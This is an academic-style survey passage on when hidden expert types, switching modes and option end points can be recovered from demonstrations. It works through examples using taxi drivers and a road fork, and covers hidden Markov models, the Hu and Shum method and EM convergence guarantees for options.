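Drivers may vary continuously in how much they care about time, rather than falling into a few groups. Bunting's *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* (2023) studies this case. The rank condition then becomes injectivity, which roughly means that two different distributions of types can't produce the same choice frequencies in every state. Bunting notes that researchers usually just assume this condition, and quotes Kasahara and Shimotsu's 2009 article, which says it "is not empirically testable from the observed data". The working paper does offer a check, since U and V are observable, but the check takes the number of types as given. In the example with three types at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the two-type version of U is invertible even though two types are too few.

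Bunting instead derives injectivity from assumptions about how people decide. The reward is a weighted sum of observed state variables, and a person's type consists of some of the weights. Random influences on each choice follow a known distribution, the analyst knows the discount factor, and one action has a reward of zero. All types face the same transitions. The state includes enough continuous variables (at least two when there are two actions) and excludes the previous action. Under these assumptions, four periods of data are enough to determine the whole distribution of types. If the number of types is finite, the data also determine that number, and the analyst does not have to set an upper limit in advance.

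Bunting applies the method to 930 New York taxi drivers, who decide after each of 14,070 trips whether to end their shift. A driver's type is the value they place on earnings, and the state consists of the hours worked and money earned so far. The estimated values have a mean of 9.04 and a median of 4.81, whereas a model with identical drivers gives a single value of 6.30. Allowing types to differ also reverses the sign of the estimated extra disutility of working beyond five hours, but neither estimate is clearly different from zero. The estimated distribution of values depends on the assumed form of the reward, so it isn't independent evidence that drivers have such a reward.

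### Sorting demonstrations by type

Even someone who knows every type's policy may not be able to tell which type produced a given demonstration. In the worked example, a driver who goes left on two of three passes has a 56% probability of being the 0.9 type, and even the best possible rule misclassifies 12% of three-pass demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with ten actions per demonstration, where a larger training set improved the estimated rewards but hardly improved the sorting of demonstrations by type.

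*Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains* (Lee, Jedra and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how accurately any algorithm can sort sequences by type, provided the algorithm remains reliable under small changes in group sizes. At best, the error rate falls exponentially with the product of sequence length and a measure of how different the two most similar types are. This measure averages the differences over states, weighted by how often a type visits them, so states where the types behave alike, or that they rarely visit, contribute little. The theorem concerns sequences of states without actions, but it can apply to experts if the analyst treats each state-action pair as a state.

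*Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (Kausik, Tan and Tewari, 2022) gives an algorithm with guarantees for decision processes. It first estimates the next-state probabilities for each state and action from each of two well-separated segments of a demonstration. Multiplying the two estimates and averaging over demonstrations gives a matrix whose K main directions span the probabilities of the K hidden processes. This reduces the problem from as many dimensions as there are states to K, although the matrix, like the two-pass figures at the fork, does not identify the individual types. The algorithm then compares demonstrations in this smaller space, groups those that are close together, and estimates a model for each group. An optional round of EM refines the groups.

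Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee requires K²S demonstrations of length K^(3/2) t_mix. Here S is the number of states and t_mix, the mixing time, is roughly how long it takes for a process's state to stop depending on where it started. The constants can be enormous, and halving the difference between the processes multiplies the required length by 64 and the required number of demonstrations by 256. Lee and colleagues calculate that when visits are spread evenly over the states, the length must grow as S³ and the number as S⁴, which they consider impractical. For their own algorithm, the required length grows as S² when there are more states than types.

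In practice, the algorithm of Kausik and colleagues needed much less. On 1,000 demonstrations from two versions of an 8×8 grid world, one of which tended to push the agent towards bad squares, it reached an average accuracy of 96.6%, compared with 73.2% for EM with random starting values and about 50% for guessing. The errors fell sharply once demonstrations were 60 to 70 steps long, nearly three times the mixing time. Both methods had the same data, so the gap reflects how easily EM settles on a poor solution, not whether the types can be identified.

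The result also doesn't show that the algorithm can separate experts with different policies, because the agent used the same policy in both versions of the grid and the transitions differed. The guarantee also relies on a difference in transitions. To use it for experts who differ only in their policies, an analyst could again treat state-action pairs as states, which enlarges the state space. The analyst also has to supply K. Kausik and colleagues suggest counting the large eigenvalues, and warn that likelihood-based methods can choose the wrong number even with infinite data.

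### What a hidden code can learn

*InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) instead trains a neural network to imitate a mixture of experts. It builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy together with a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's. The policy is trained to make them harder to distinguish. InfoGAIL adds a hidden code c, which is drawn at the start of each generated demonstration and then kept fixed. The method assumes that the code's probability distribution, or prior, is known.

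A network could ignore the code and imitate the average expert. To prevent this, Li and colleagues reward mutual information, which measures how much the generated behaviour reveals about the code. They can't calculate it directly, so they train a second network to predict the code from the behaviour, and its success gives a lower bound. A high value guarantees that different codes lead to recognisably different behaviour, but not that the codes match the expert's types.

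In the fork example, suppose the prior correctly gives two codes equal probability. The true probabilities of going left are 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6, but 1 and 0.2 have the same average. A discriminator that sees one state and action at a time can't separate these solutions. The mutual-information term favours the wrong solution, because a single turn then reveals 0.61 bits about the code, compared with 0.30 bits under the true probabilities. Pairs of turns would expose the error, since the wrong codes produce two lefts 52% of the time instead of 45%. InfoGAIL's objective also includes a term that favours random behaviour and may counteract the mutual-information term, so the outcome depends on how the designer weights the terms.

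A wrong prior causes a separate problem. If 80% of experts belong to one type but the prior gives each of two codes 50% probability, the codes can't match both types exactly.

In a test with three kinds of circular path, InfoGAIL separated all three, while ordinary GAIL and direct copying of the expert's actions did not. Li and colleagues gave InfoGAIL's code three equally likely values. Each observation contained the agent's last five positions, so the discriminator received part of the path rather than a single point.

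## When can modes that switch over time be recovered?

A driver who commutes for ten blocks and then looks for parking has no fixed type, so no single hidden cause links all the choices in the demonstration. But neighbouring choices are still linked, because modes usually last more than one step. The standard model for this is the hidden Markov model, in which the mode changes from step to step with fixed probabilities and the active mode alone sets the probabilities of what the observer records. A demonstration fits the model exactly if every block is alike, so that T(j|k,s) and π_k(a|s) reduce to T(j|k) and π_k(a).

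Once we know the mode on the present block, earlier actions tell us nothing more about later ones. Past, present and future actions are therefore independent given the present mode, and they can stand in for the three choices of a driver with a fixed type. For three blocks,

P(a₁, a₂, a₃) = Σ P(z₂ = k) × P(a₁|z₂ = k) × π_k(a₂) × P(a₃|z₂ = k).

Suppose, as before, that a driver slows on a block with probability 0.1 when commuting and 0.7 when searching, but that the driver's mode can also change between blocks, staying the same with probability 0.8 and switching otherwise. A driver who is searching now slows on the next block with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, and a driver who is commuting now does so with probability 0.22. Behavior on the next block is therefore evidence about the current mode, though weaker evidence than behavior on the current block.

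The driver slows on 40% of blocks. If the blocks were independent, the driver would slow on both blocks of any pair 16% of the time. The actual figure is 21.4% for neighbouring blocks and 19.24% for blocks two apart, so the excess is 0.054 at distance one and 0.0324 at distance two. Each extra block of distance multiplies the excess by 0.6, which is the probability of keeping the mode minus the probability of changing it. The excess for two choices made in the same mode is therefore 0.054 / 0.6 = 0.09, the same as for two passes of the fork with fixed types.

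As at the fork, the analyst then needs a third-order figure, here the probability that the driver slows on three blocks in a row. It is 0.12016, which is exactly 0.4³ + 0.4 × (0.054 + 0.054 + 0.0324). If one mode were more common than the other, there would be a further term, so the two modes must be equally common. Their slowing probabilities are therefore 0.4 ± √0.09, or 0.1 and 0.7.

If the driver kept the mode with probability 0.5, every excess would be zero, just as for the driver who redraws the mode at every step. With a probability of 0.55, the modes are identifiable but hard to estimate. The excess at distance two is then 0.0009, and the analyst would need about 280,000 independent demonstrations of three blocks to make it twice its standard error, compared with about 220 in the original example. The modes can also be identified when the driver changes mode on most blocks, because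 the excess between neighbouring blocks is then negative.

### The standard conditions and what happens without them

The model is unique up to relabelling of the modes if the analyst knows K, the modes' action distributions are linearly independent, and the matrix of mode transition probabilities has full rank, which means that no mode's row of next-mode probabilities is a weighted sum of the other rows. Alexandrovich and colleagues credit this theorem to Gassiat and colleagues. Allman and colleagues had already proved uniqueness for almost all models when the observations take finitely many values, and *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (2013) gives conditions on the Kruskal rank that guarantee it for a particular model.

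Linear independence is a demanding condition. Alexandrovich and colleagues give the example of a financial market with calm, turbulent and intermediate periods, where the intermediate distribution may well be a blend of the other two. Their theorem requires the distributions to be distinct instead of linearly independent. It also requires full rank and an ergodic chain, in which the driver can get from any mode to any other and the modes don't follow a rigid cycle. If the mode frequencies are no longer changing, 2K + 1 consecutive observations are enough. Otherwise, (2K + 1)(K² − 2K + 2) + 1 are enough, which is 11 for two modes and 36 for three. Fewer are sometimes sufficient, as with the three blocks above.

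Their counterexample for the rank condition is the split mode described earlier. Suppose a commuting driver always goes straight on, while a searching driver chooses between a "left" submode and a "right" submode at every junction:

| From \ to | Commute | Search left | Search right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Search left | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Search right | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

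The last two rows are equal, so the rank is two. The submodes could turn left with probabilities 1 and 0, or with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the demonstrations would look the same. The three action distributions are linearly independent in both versions, so their independence isn't enough to identify the modes without full rank. A two-mode model in which a searching driver turns left or right with equal probability fits just as well.

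The distinctness condition fails for the driver who sometimes searches with the radio on. Even if the transition matrix has full rank, we can't tell from the demonstrations how often the driver turns the radio on or off.

Under the same conditions, the analyst can also recover the number of modes from long enough sequences. Alexandrovich and colleagues prove that no model with fewer modes can reproduce a true model that meets these conditions. Larger models can, by splitting modes, so the analyst should look for the smallest number that fits. The required sequence length grows with the true K, which the analyst doesn't know in advance. The analyst can therefore miss a mode if the sequence is too short, just as three passes of a fork could not distinguish three types from two.

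### When the state changes along the way

In most demonstrations the blocks differ, because the driver's actions affect which state comes next, and the state affects both the action and the chance of a mode change. The argument from three views can still work if the analyst selects demonstrations that pass through the same three states and divides by the environment's transition probabilities, as Kasahara and Shimotsu did for fixed types. This leaves an array over the three actions, with the mode at the middle state as the hidden variable. The mode transition matrix must now have full rank at the states on that path. Every combination of actions must also be able to lead through those states, which is true of slowing down or keeping speed but usually not of turning left or right.

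Econometricians have a more general method. Hu and Shum (2008), in *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables*, allow the hidden variable to depend on earlier states and actions, and to affect the next state directly. The driver may also have habits. Let w_t be whatever the observer records at step t. The method starts from two assumptions:

- The next record and mode depend only on the present record and mode.
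- Given the last record and the present mode, the previous mode has no further effect on the present record. Hu and Shum call this limited feedback.

For four consecutive records, these assumptions give

P(w₄, w₃|w₂, w₁) = Σ P(w₄|w₃, k) × P(w₃|w₂, k) × P(k|w₂, w₁),

where k is the mode at step 3. Now hold w₃ at a value u and w₂ at a value v, and let the outer records vary. In the version for discrete modes, Hu and Shum sort the outer records into K groups, so that the probabilities fill a matrix M(u,v) with K rows and K columns. The sum then becomes a product of three matrices:

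M(u,v) = F(u) D(u,v) B(v).

Column k of F(u) contains the probabilities of the next record in mode k. D(u,v) is diagonal, with entries P(u|v,k), and B(v) contains the probabilities of the modes given the earlier records. (For a hidden variable on a continuous scale, integral operators replace the matrices.) Only M is observable, but F doesn't depend on v and B doesn't depend on u, so the analyst can eliminate unknowns by comparing different values. With a second value u*,

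M(u,v) M(u*,v)⁻¹ = F(u) D(u,v) D(u*,v)⁻¹ F(u*)⁻¹,

and B has disappeared. The analyst repeats this with a second value v* and multiplies the first result by the inverse of the second, which removes F(u*) as well. The result is F(u) Λ F(u)⁻¹, where Λ is diagonal with entries

λ_k = [P(u|v,k) × P(u*|v*,k)] / [P(u*|v,k) × P(u|v*,k)].

The λ's are the eigenvalues of a matrix that the analyst can calculate from the data, and the columns of F(u) are its eigenvectors. Each column must sum to 1, which fixes its scale. This step works if the inverses exist, which the analyst can check from the data, and if the λ's are finite and distinct.

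The eigenvectors come in no particular order, and the analyst gets a separate set for each u. This would matter less with a fixed type, but to learn how a driver changes modes, the analyst has to match the modes found after one record with those found after another. Hu and Shum assume that some known feature of the next record, such as its mean or median, always ranks the modes in the same order. For the driver, this could mean assuming that someone who is searching now is always more likely to slow on the next block than someone who is not. The labels would be swapped on any street where that is false.

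Finally, the analyst has to link the modes at steps 2 and 3, which requires F for both steps. If the probabilities don't change over time, F is the same for both and four records are enough. Otherwise the analyst needs a fifth record.

Hu and Shum tested the procedure on simulated data with two modes and a record that is either 0 or 1. In one mode, the record repeats its previous value 95% of the time. In the other, it is 1 with probability 0.4 after a 0 and 0.5 after a 1. The λ's are 361 and 1.5, so the modes are easy to distinguish in theory. With a sample size of 50,000, the estimates of one transition probability averaged 0.045 over 200 runs, close to the 0.0475 from an estimator that was given the modes. But their standard error was 0.075, compared with 0.002 for that estimator.

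### Applying the method to demonstrations

Hu and Shum pair each state with the action taken in it, which makes their method fail on ordinary demonstrations, where the mode affects the environment only through the action. In that case, P(u|v,k) is the environment's probability of the state multiplied by π_k(a|s). Since u and u* each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator of λ_k, the policies cancel and all modes have the same eigenvalue. Hu and Shum encounter this problem in the bus engine replacement model, where their conditions fail if the hidden variable affects only how attractive it is to keep the old engine, but hold if it affects how fast the bus accumulates mileage.

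The timing of a mode switch can also violate limited feedback. Suppose a driver starts searching when the office comes into view. If the driver is searching now, the chance that the office has only just come into view depends on whether the driver was already searching a block earlier.

Both problems disappear if each record instead pairs an action with the state that follows it. The state in which the driver chooses the current action then belongs to the previous record, and λ_k compares how a mode behaves in two states. For example, suppose a narrow street and a wide street both lead into the same block. Commuters slow with probability 0.1 on either street, while searchers slow with probability 0.7 on the narrow one and 0.4 on the wide one. λ_k is the odds of slowing on the narrow street divided by the odds on the wide street, which is 1 for commuters and (0.7/0.3) / (0.4/0.6) = 3.5 for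 searchers.

The method can therefore recover modes that affect only the driver's choices, provided that the modes respond differently to a change of state. If all streets are alike, every λ is 1 and the method fails, although the simpler argument from three views still works. The λ's must also be finite, which rules out some modes that never take a particular action. According to Hu and Shum, most applied models avoid zero probabilities by adding random influences to each choice.

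### When observations depend on their own past

A driver's speed depends on the speed a moment earlier as well as on the mode. Statisticians call such a model a Markov switching model. The usual proofs for hidden Markov models don't apply, because neighbouring observations are not independent given the modes.

Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems*, treat each possible sequence of modes as one component of a very large mixture. With K modes and n steps there are Kⁿ components. By the theorem of Yakowitz and Spragins, the mixture is unique if the components are linearly independent, and the paper proves this under three assumptions:

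- The first observation is normally distributed in each mode, and so is each later one given the one before. The mean and covariance may be nonlinear functions of the previous observation.
- Any two modes differ in the mean or covariance of the first observation, and also in these functions for at least one value of the previous observation.
- The functions are analytic, which roughly means that they are so smooth that their values in any small region determine them everywhere.

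The data then determine the number of modes, each mode's mean and covariance functions, and the probability of every sequence of modes, up to relabelling. If the modes follow a first-order chain with constant probabilities, the data also determine its transition matrix. If a neural network represents the functions, the data don't determine its weights, because different weights can produce the same function.

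The theorem doesn't require a full-rank transition matrix or any persistence. Identifiability comes from the assumed form of the distributions, as it did with the steering angles at a single fork. But assuming analyticity excludes some plausible drivers. If commuters and searchers drive identically above 80 km/h and differently below it, no pair of analytic functions can describe both exactly.

If the observer sees only a transformed version of the variables, such as video instead of position and speed, the model becomes a switching dynamical system. The 2023 paper proves that, under further conditions, the underlying variables are unique up to an affine transformation, meaning that they may be stretched, mixed and shifted. *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (Balsells-Rodas, Matsui and colleagues, January 2026) narrows this ambiguity to reordering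 and rescaling under stronger assumptions.

The 2026 paper is mainly about observations that depend on several earlier ones. With three lags, for instance, the third speed measurement appears in the distributions of the fourth, fifth and sixth, so the components overlap in complicated ways. The proof groups the measurements into blocks of three, so that only neighbouring blocks overlap. Under similar assumptions about normal distributions and analytic functions, the data again determine the number of modes and how each one behaves.

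*Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families*, from June 2026, also allows variables to affect each other within a single time step. Its example is insulin, which acts on glucose in less than the five minutes between readings. The noise can come from various continuous distributions, including the gamma and Laplace distributions, but a finite set of polynomial terms must capture every difference between modes. Again the data determine the modes and the probabilities of switching between them, up to relabelling. Determining which variable affects which requires further causal assumptions.

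This June result assumes that the modes don't depend on past observations, so it doesn't cover the driver who starts searching after seeing the office. The paper cites a 2025 extension by Balsells-Rodas and co-authors that allows such dependence for normal distributions.

### Experts with only a few actions

Many experts choose from a short list of actions, and not all of these theorems apply to them.

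| Result | Observations | Can the state affect mode changes? | Must successive modes be related? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandrovich and colleagues | Any kind, including two actions | No | Yes |
| Hu and Shum, discrete modes | Any kind with enough variation | Yes | Yes |
| Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026 | Continuous, normally distributed | No | No |
| *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* | Continuous, wider family | No | No |

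The last two results don't carry over to unrestricted policies over a few actions. With |A| actions, such a policy is a list of |A| probabilities in each state, so at most |A| policies can be linearly independent there. Even two modes can fail the test of Yakowitz and Spragins, as they did at the fork. With discrete actions, the information has to come from the relation between successive steps. *Identifiable Markov Switching Models with Instantaneous Effects and Exponential Families* mentions earlier work by An and co-authors (2013) on switching models with four consecutive discrete variables.

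The limit of |A| also affects Hu and Shum's method. If the next record is a single action and the state it leads to, only the action carries information about the mode, so F(u) can't be inverted when there are more modes than actions. The method also can't recover a continuous hidden variable, such as the driver's patience, from purely discrete records.

Longer sequences can overcome the limit for discrete modes. Suppose a driver has three modes, which slow with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 on identical blocks. The driver keeps the current mode with probability 0.8 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.1. On a single block, the middle mode has the same probability of slowing as an even mixture of the other two. But the probability of slowing on both this block and the next is 0.160 when the driver starts in the middle mode and 0.223 for the mixture. The three modes' distributions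 over pairs of actions are therefore linearly independent, even though their distributions over single actions are not.

The analyst can combine such a pair into one observation, as with fixed types. *Estimating multivariate latent-structure models* (2016) describes the general method of unfolding an array with many dimensions into one with three. A block of m actions has |A|^m possible values, so m must be large enough that |A|^m ≥ K, and sometimes larger. For identical blocks, the theorem of Alexandrovich and colleagues guarantees that seven consecutive actions are enough for any three distinct modes that meet its other conditions, even with two possible actions.

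Observing the driver in different states can also help distinguish modes. Suppose the driver slows with probability 0.1 on both a residential street and a shopping street when commuting. When looking for parking, the probability is 0.4 on the residential street and 0.7 on the shopping street, and when looking for a house number, it is 0.7 on the residential street and 0.1 on the shopping street. The probability when looking for parking is the average of the other two on the residential street but not on the shopping street. If the driver keeps and changes modes as in the last example, a demonstration that continues from one street to the other can distinguish all three modes.

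However, some states give no information about the mode, such as a red light where every driver stops. The analyst can still use the blocks before and after the light to estimate how often drivers switch from commuting to searching between them. But these frequencies depend only on the product of two transition matrices, one for reaching the light and one for reaching the next block, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. So even with unlimited data, the analyst can't tell whether a driver switched modes on reaching the light or on reaching the next block.

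The full-rank condition can also fail where the driver's purpose seems clearest. If every driver is searching once the office comes into view, whatever their previous mode, all rows of the transition matrix for that state are the same. The rest of the drive then contains no information about the previous mode, so the analyst has to identify the earlier modes from the blocks before the office.

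## When can options and their end points be recovered?

If an expert uses options, an analyst who has recovered the mode transition probabilities T(j|k,s) still has to split them into the probability β_k(s) that option k ends on reaching state s and the probability μ(j|s) that the expert then chooses option j. The split matters for inferring goals because a state where an option usually ends looks like a subgoal.

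The difficulty, as noted earlier, is that an option that the expert ends and immediately chooses again looks just like one that continues. Fox, Krishnan and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options*, give a formula that builds up the probability of a demonstration one step at a time. The ending and choice probabilities enter each later step only through the mode transition probabilities, which for a change of option are

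T(j|k,s) = β_k(s) μ(j|s) for j ≠ k.

Two option models are therefore observationally equivalent if they agree on these values, the mode policies and the starting probabilities. We can then use elementary algebra to determine whether the split is unique.

### Two options

The probability of staying in an option adds no information, because the probabilities for each k sum to 1. With two options, each state therefore supplies two equations, T(2|1) = β₁μ(2) and T(1|2) = β₂μ(1), for three unknowns. Take the earlier driver who commutes or searches for parking, and who changes mode with probability 0.2 on each block. At least two option models fit:

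| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses commuting after an ending | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chooses searching after an ending | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Commuting ends | 0.4 | 1 |
| Searching ends | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Commuting to searching | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Searching to commuting | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 |

In model C, the driver reconsiders every 2.5 blocks on average. In model D, the driver reconsiders on every block while commuting and on every fourth block while searching. In both models, an unbroken stretch of commuting lasts five blocks on average, and no recording can distinguish the two models.

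The models do predict different behavior if the driver's choices change. Suppose the driver gets a reserved parking space and never chooses to search again, but finishes a search already under way. That search would last 2.5 blocks on average in model C and four in model D.

Because no probability can exceed 1, the data still restrict μ(1) to between T(1|2) and 1 − T(2|1), which are 0.2 and 0.8 here. Each option's ending probability can then be anything from 0.25 to 1. The range is narrower where the driver changes option more often. If a commuting driver starts searching with probability 0.9 when the office comes into view, commuting must end there with probability at least 0.9. An analyst can therefore conclude that a state is an end point if the expert nearly always changes option there, but cannot rule out a state where the expert seldom does.

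The equations also imply that T(2|1) + T(1|2) is at most 1, so two options can't describe a driver who changes mode on most blocks. If the sum is exactly 1 and both terms are positive, the split is unique, and both options end at every step. But this driver redraws the mode at every step, so we can't recover the mode policies from the demonstrations.

### Three or more options

K options give K(K − 1) equations and 2K − 1 unknowns in each state. For three options that is six equations and five unknowns. Suppose the driver can also look for a petrol station, and that the transition probabilities on some block are:

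| From \ to | Commute | Search for parking | Look for petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Search for parking | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Look for petrol | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.84 |

After commuting, the driver chooses parking over petrol at odds of 3 to 2. After parking, the driver chooses commuting over petrol at odds of 5 to 2. The choice probabilities for commuting, parking and petrol are therefore in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2, or 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing a transition probability by the choice probability of the option the driver switches to gives the ending probability of the option the driver leaves. This is 0.12/0.3 = 0.4 for commuting, 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for parking and 0.10/0.5 = 0.2 for petrol.

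The third row provides a check on the option model. Its odds of commuting against parking must be 5 to 3, and they are. A driver who always went from commuting to parking to petrol and back to commuting would fail this check, because their next option depends on the one that has just ended, which the model doesn't allow.

If the driver sometimes chooses each of the three options in a state, this method works as long as at least two of them can end there. This condition can easily fail, because a subtask often ends only at its own goal. Suppose that only the petrol option can end at the petrol station. The analyst then learns the odds of commuting against parking, but not how often the driver finishes with petrol and chooses it again. If the driver switches from petrol to another option there with probability 0.16, the petrol option's ending probability could be anything from 0.16 to 1. Adding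 more options doesn't help if each one ends in a different place.

On the other hand, options easily satisfy one condition for recovering T, that the transition matrix has full rank. Its determinant is the product of 1 − β_k over all options, multiplied by 1 + Σ β_k μ(k) / (1 − β_k). This is positive, so the matrix has full rank, whenever no option is certain to end in the state. If two options are both certain to end there, their rows are equal and the condition fails.

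### What settles the case of two options

With two options, the analyst needs a restriction or a further piece of information. Several would do:

- **Ending probabilities that are the same in every state.** Each state then gives an equation T(2|1,s)/β₁ + T(1|2,s)/β₂ = 1 with the same two unknowns, and two states are enough if their transition probabilities are not proportional. Suppose the driver of model C chooses commuting with probability 0.75 on a second street. The transition probabilities there are 0.1 and 0.3. Only β₁ = β₂ = 0.4 satisfies both equations, which excludes model D.
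- **Options that are equally likely to end in a given state.** Their common ending probability is then T(2|1) + T(1|2), or 0.4 in the example.
- **Demonstrations that begin with a fresh choice.** The share of demonstrations that begin in each option then equals μ in the starting state. In model C half of them would begin with commuting, and in model D 80%. This doesn't help if the camera first catches the driver in the middle of a journey, and it reveals nothing about states where no demonstration begins.

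Assuming the choice probabilities are the same in every state is not enough, because n states would give 2n equations with 2n + 1 unknowns (2n ending probabilities and one choice probability).

### Fitting options with EM

In practice, analysts usually fit the whole option model at once. Daniel, van Hoof and colleagues (2016) did this with EM in *Probabilistic inference for determining options in reinforcement learning*, treating both the active option and its end point as hidden. The analyst has to choose the number of options beforehand.

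In the E-step, the first half of each iteration, the algorithm uses its current parameter estimates to compute the probability of each option and each ending at every step, given the whole recording. It does this by multiplying the results of a forward pass, which uses the evidence from earlier steps, and a backward pass, which uses the evidence from later ones. Fox and colleagues note that computation grows only as K² times the length of the recording, although the number of possible option sequences grows exponentially. The environment's transition probabilities cancel, so the analyst doesn't need to know them.

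In the second half, the M-step, the algorithm re-fits the parameters with these probabilities as weights. If every probability is a separate entry in a table, the new values are ratios of expected counts. The new β_k(s) is the expected number of times option k ended on reaching s, divided by the expected number of times the expert reached s with option k active. The new μ(j|s) is the fraction of expected endings in s after which the expert chose option j. For other kinds of policy, Daniel and colleagues split the M-step into separate problems, such as a logistic regression for each option's endings.

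Zhang and Paschalidis found an error in the earlier derivation by Daniel and colleagues, which defines the forward and backward quantities as if later states carried no evidence about the present option. Later states can carry such evidence, since a driver who ends up circling the side streets was probably searching. The error appears to be in the definitions rather than the computation, because the step-by-step formulas in the two papers agree for ordinary options.

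Daniel and colleagues state that EM converges to a local maximum of the likelihood. This doesn't help choose between models C and D, which have the same likelihood. Suppose the driver commutes on two successive blocks. The probability that commuting ended in between and the driver chose it again is 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 25% in model C, but 100% in model D. If EM starts at either model, the E-step uses that model's probability, and with unlimited data the M-step turns it back into the same ending probability. EM therefore stays at the model where it started, and the starting values determine the end points it reports.

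Daniel and colleagues mainly wanted to help robots learn, so they also describe a version that gives more weight to actions with better estimated outcomes. The resulting options may perform better than those the demonstrator used, but they are no longer estimates of the demonstrator's options.

### A convergence guarantee, and what it assumes

Zhang and Paschalidis proved what they believe to be the first performance guarantee for learning options from states and actions alone. They first had to change the model. An ordinary option that doesn't end must continue, so the present option can depend strongly on the option many steps earlier. The proof needs this dependence to fade at every step. In their variant, "options with failure", an option that doesn't end still gives way with a fixed probability ζ to one drawn uniformly from all K options, possibly the same one. For j ≠ k this gives

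T(j|k,s) = β_k(s) μ(j|s) + (1 − β_k(s)) ζ/K.

The change was made for the proof and isn't based on evidence about experts. Zhang and Paschalidis suggest that a longer argument, covering several steps at a time, might work for ordinary options.

Failure doesn't remove the ambiguity between ending an option and choosing the next one. Subtracting ζ/K from the switching probability leaves β_k(s) (μ(j|s) − ζ/K), which has the same product form as before. For example, with two options and ζ = 0.1, ending probabilities of 0.4 and 0.4 with choice probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a switching probability of 0.23 in both directions. Ending probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 with choice probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 give the same switching probabilities.

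The guarantee concerns a single long recording and rests on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning | For the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | The analyst knows K, ζ and the form of the policies, and only the parameters are unknown | Nothing outside the option model affects the driving |
| Non-degeneracy | Every action, ending and choice has positive probability in every state | No option is certain to end at its goal or certain to continue elsewhere |
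| Differentiability | The probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters | Almost no restriction |
| Stationary start | The frequencies of options and states have settled before the recording begins | The camera starts in the middle of a very long drive |
| Strong concavity | With unlimited data and the true parameters in the E-step, the M-step's objective curves downwards everywhere, by at least λ | Hard to check |
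| Unique updates | Near the true parameters, the M-step has a single best answer, both with unlimited data and with the actual recording | Usually mild for the actual recording, harder to check for unlimited data |

Zhang and Paschalidis justify the stationary start for environments in which some action can lead from any state to any other in one step, but few street maps allow that. A recording that starts mid-drive also doesn't start with a fresh choice, so the first option reveals nothing extra about μ.

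The proof begins with an idealised version of EM that has an infinitely long recording. Let θ* stand for the true parameters and M(θ) for the result of one iteration from a guess θ. If the E-step uses θ instead of θ*, the slope of the M-step's objective at M(θ) changes by at most g times the distance between them, for some constant g. Zhang and Paschalidis's third theorem states that, for every θ within some radius R of the truth,

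‖M(θ) − θ*‖ ≤ κ ‖θ − θ*‖, where κ = g/λ.

If κ is below 1, each iteration reduces the distance between the guess and the truth to at most κ times its previous value. Roughly, κ is small when the active option is fairly clear from the recording, because the result of the E-step then barely depends on the current guess.

The fourth theorem covers real recordings. Choose a tolerance Δ of at most (1 − κ)R and an acceptable probability of failure. If κ is below 1, there is some length of recording beyond which, except with that probability, the guess θ_m after m iterations satisfies

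‖θ_m − θ*‖ ≤ κᵐ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖ + Δ/(1 − κ),

provided that the starting guess θ₀ lies within R of the truth. For example, with κ = 0.9, Δ = 0.001 and a starting distance of 0.2, the bound falls to about 0.034 after 20 iterations and never goes below 0.01.

The theorem gives no minimum recording length, and Zhang and Paschalidis acknowledge that κ < 1 is hard to verify in practice. Their upper bound for g contains the factor 4K/(ε²ζ), where ε is half the smallest probability of ending or continuing that the model allows. In their small example this factor is 32,000, so the bound is far too loose to show that κ is below 1. The factor also grows without limit as ζ approaches zero, where the model becomes the ordinary option model.

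### Two meanings of "identifiability"

The first half of Zhang and Paschalidis's last assumption is that, with unlimited data, the M-step has one best answer for a given guess. They call this "identifiability", but more than one policy could still fit the expert's behaviour.

In the fork example from earlier, each M-step has a unique answer even though infinitely many policies fit. Suppose EM starts at model B, where the modes turn left with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, and keeps the modes equally common. The E-step attributes three quarters of the left turns and one quarter of the right turns to the first mode. The M-step then sets the first mode's probability of turning left to 3/4, the value it started with. EM also stays where it starts at model A and at every other pair of probabilities that average to one half.

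The condition κ < 1 is what rules this out. Suppose some θ′ within the radius R is observationally equivalent to θ*. Zhang and Paschalidis prove that EM with unlimited data stays at θ* once it is there, and their argument applies equally to θ′:

1. A step of EM that raises the M-step's objective raises the expected log-likelihood by at least as much.
2. No parameters can have a higher expected log-likelihood than θ′, because θ′ already gives the true distribution of the data.
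3. The M-step therefore can't improve on θ′, and since its best answer is unique, M(θ′) = θ′.

Putting this into the third theorem gives ‖θ′ − θ*‖ ≤ κ ‖θ′ − θ*‖. If κ is below 1, the distance must be zero. Assuming κ < 1 therefore rules out any other parameters within R of the truth that fit the behaviour equally well. The theorem shows that EM can find a locally unique answer, but the analyst has to establish the uniqueness some other way.

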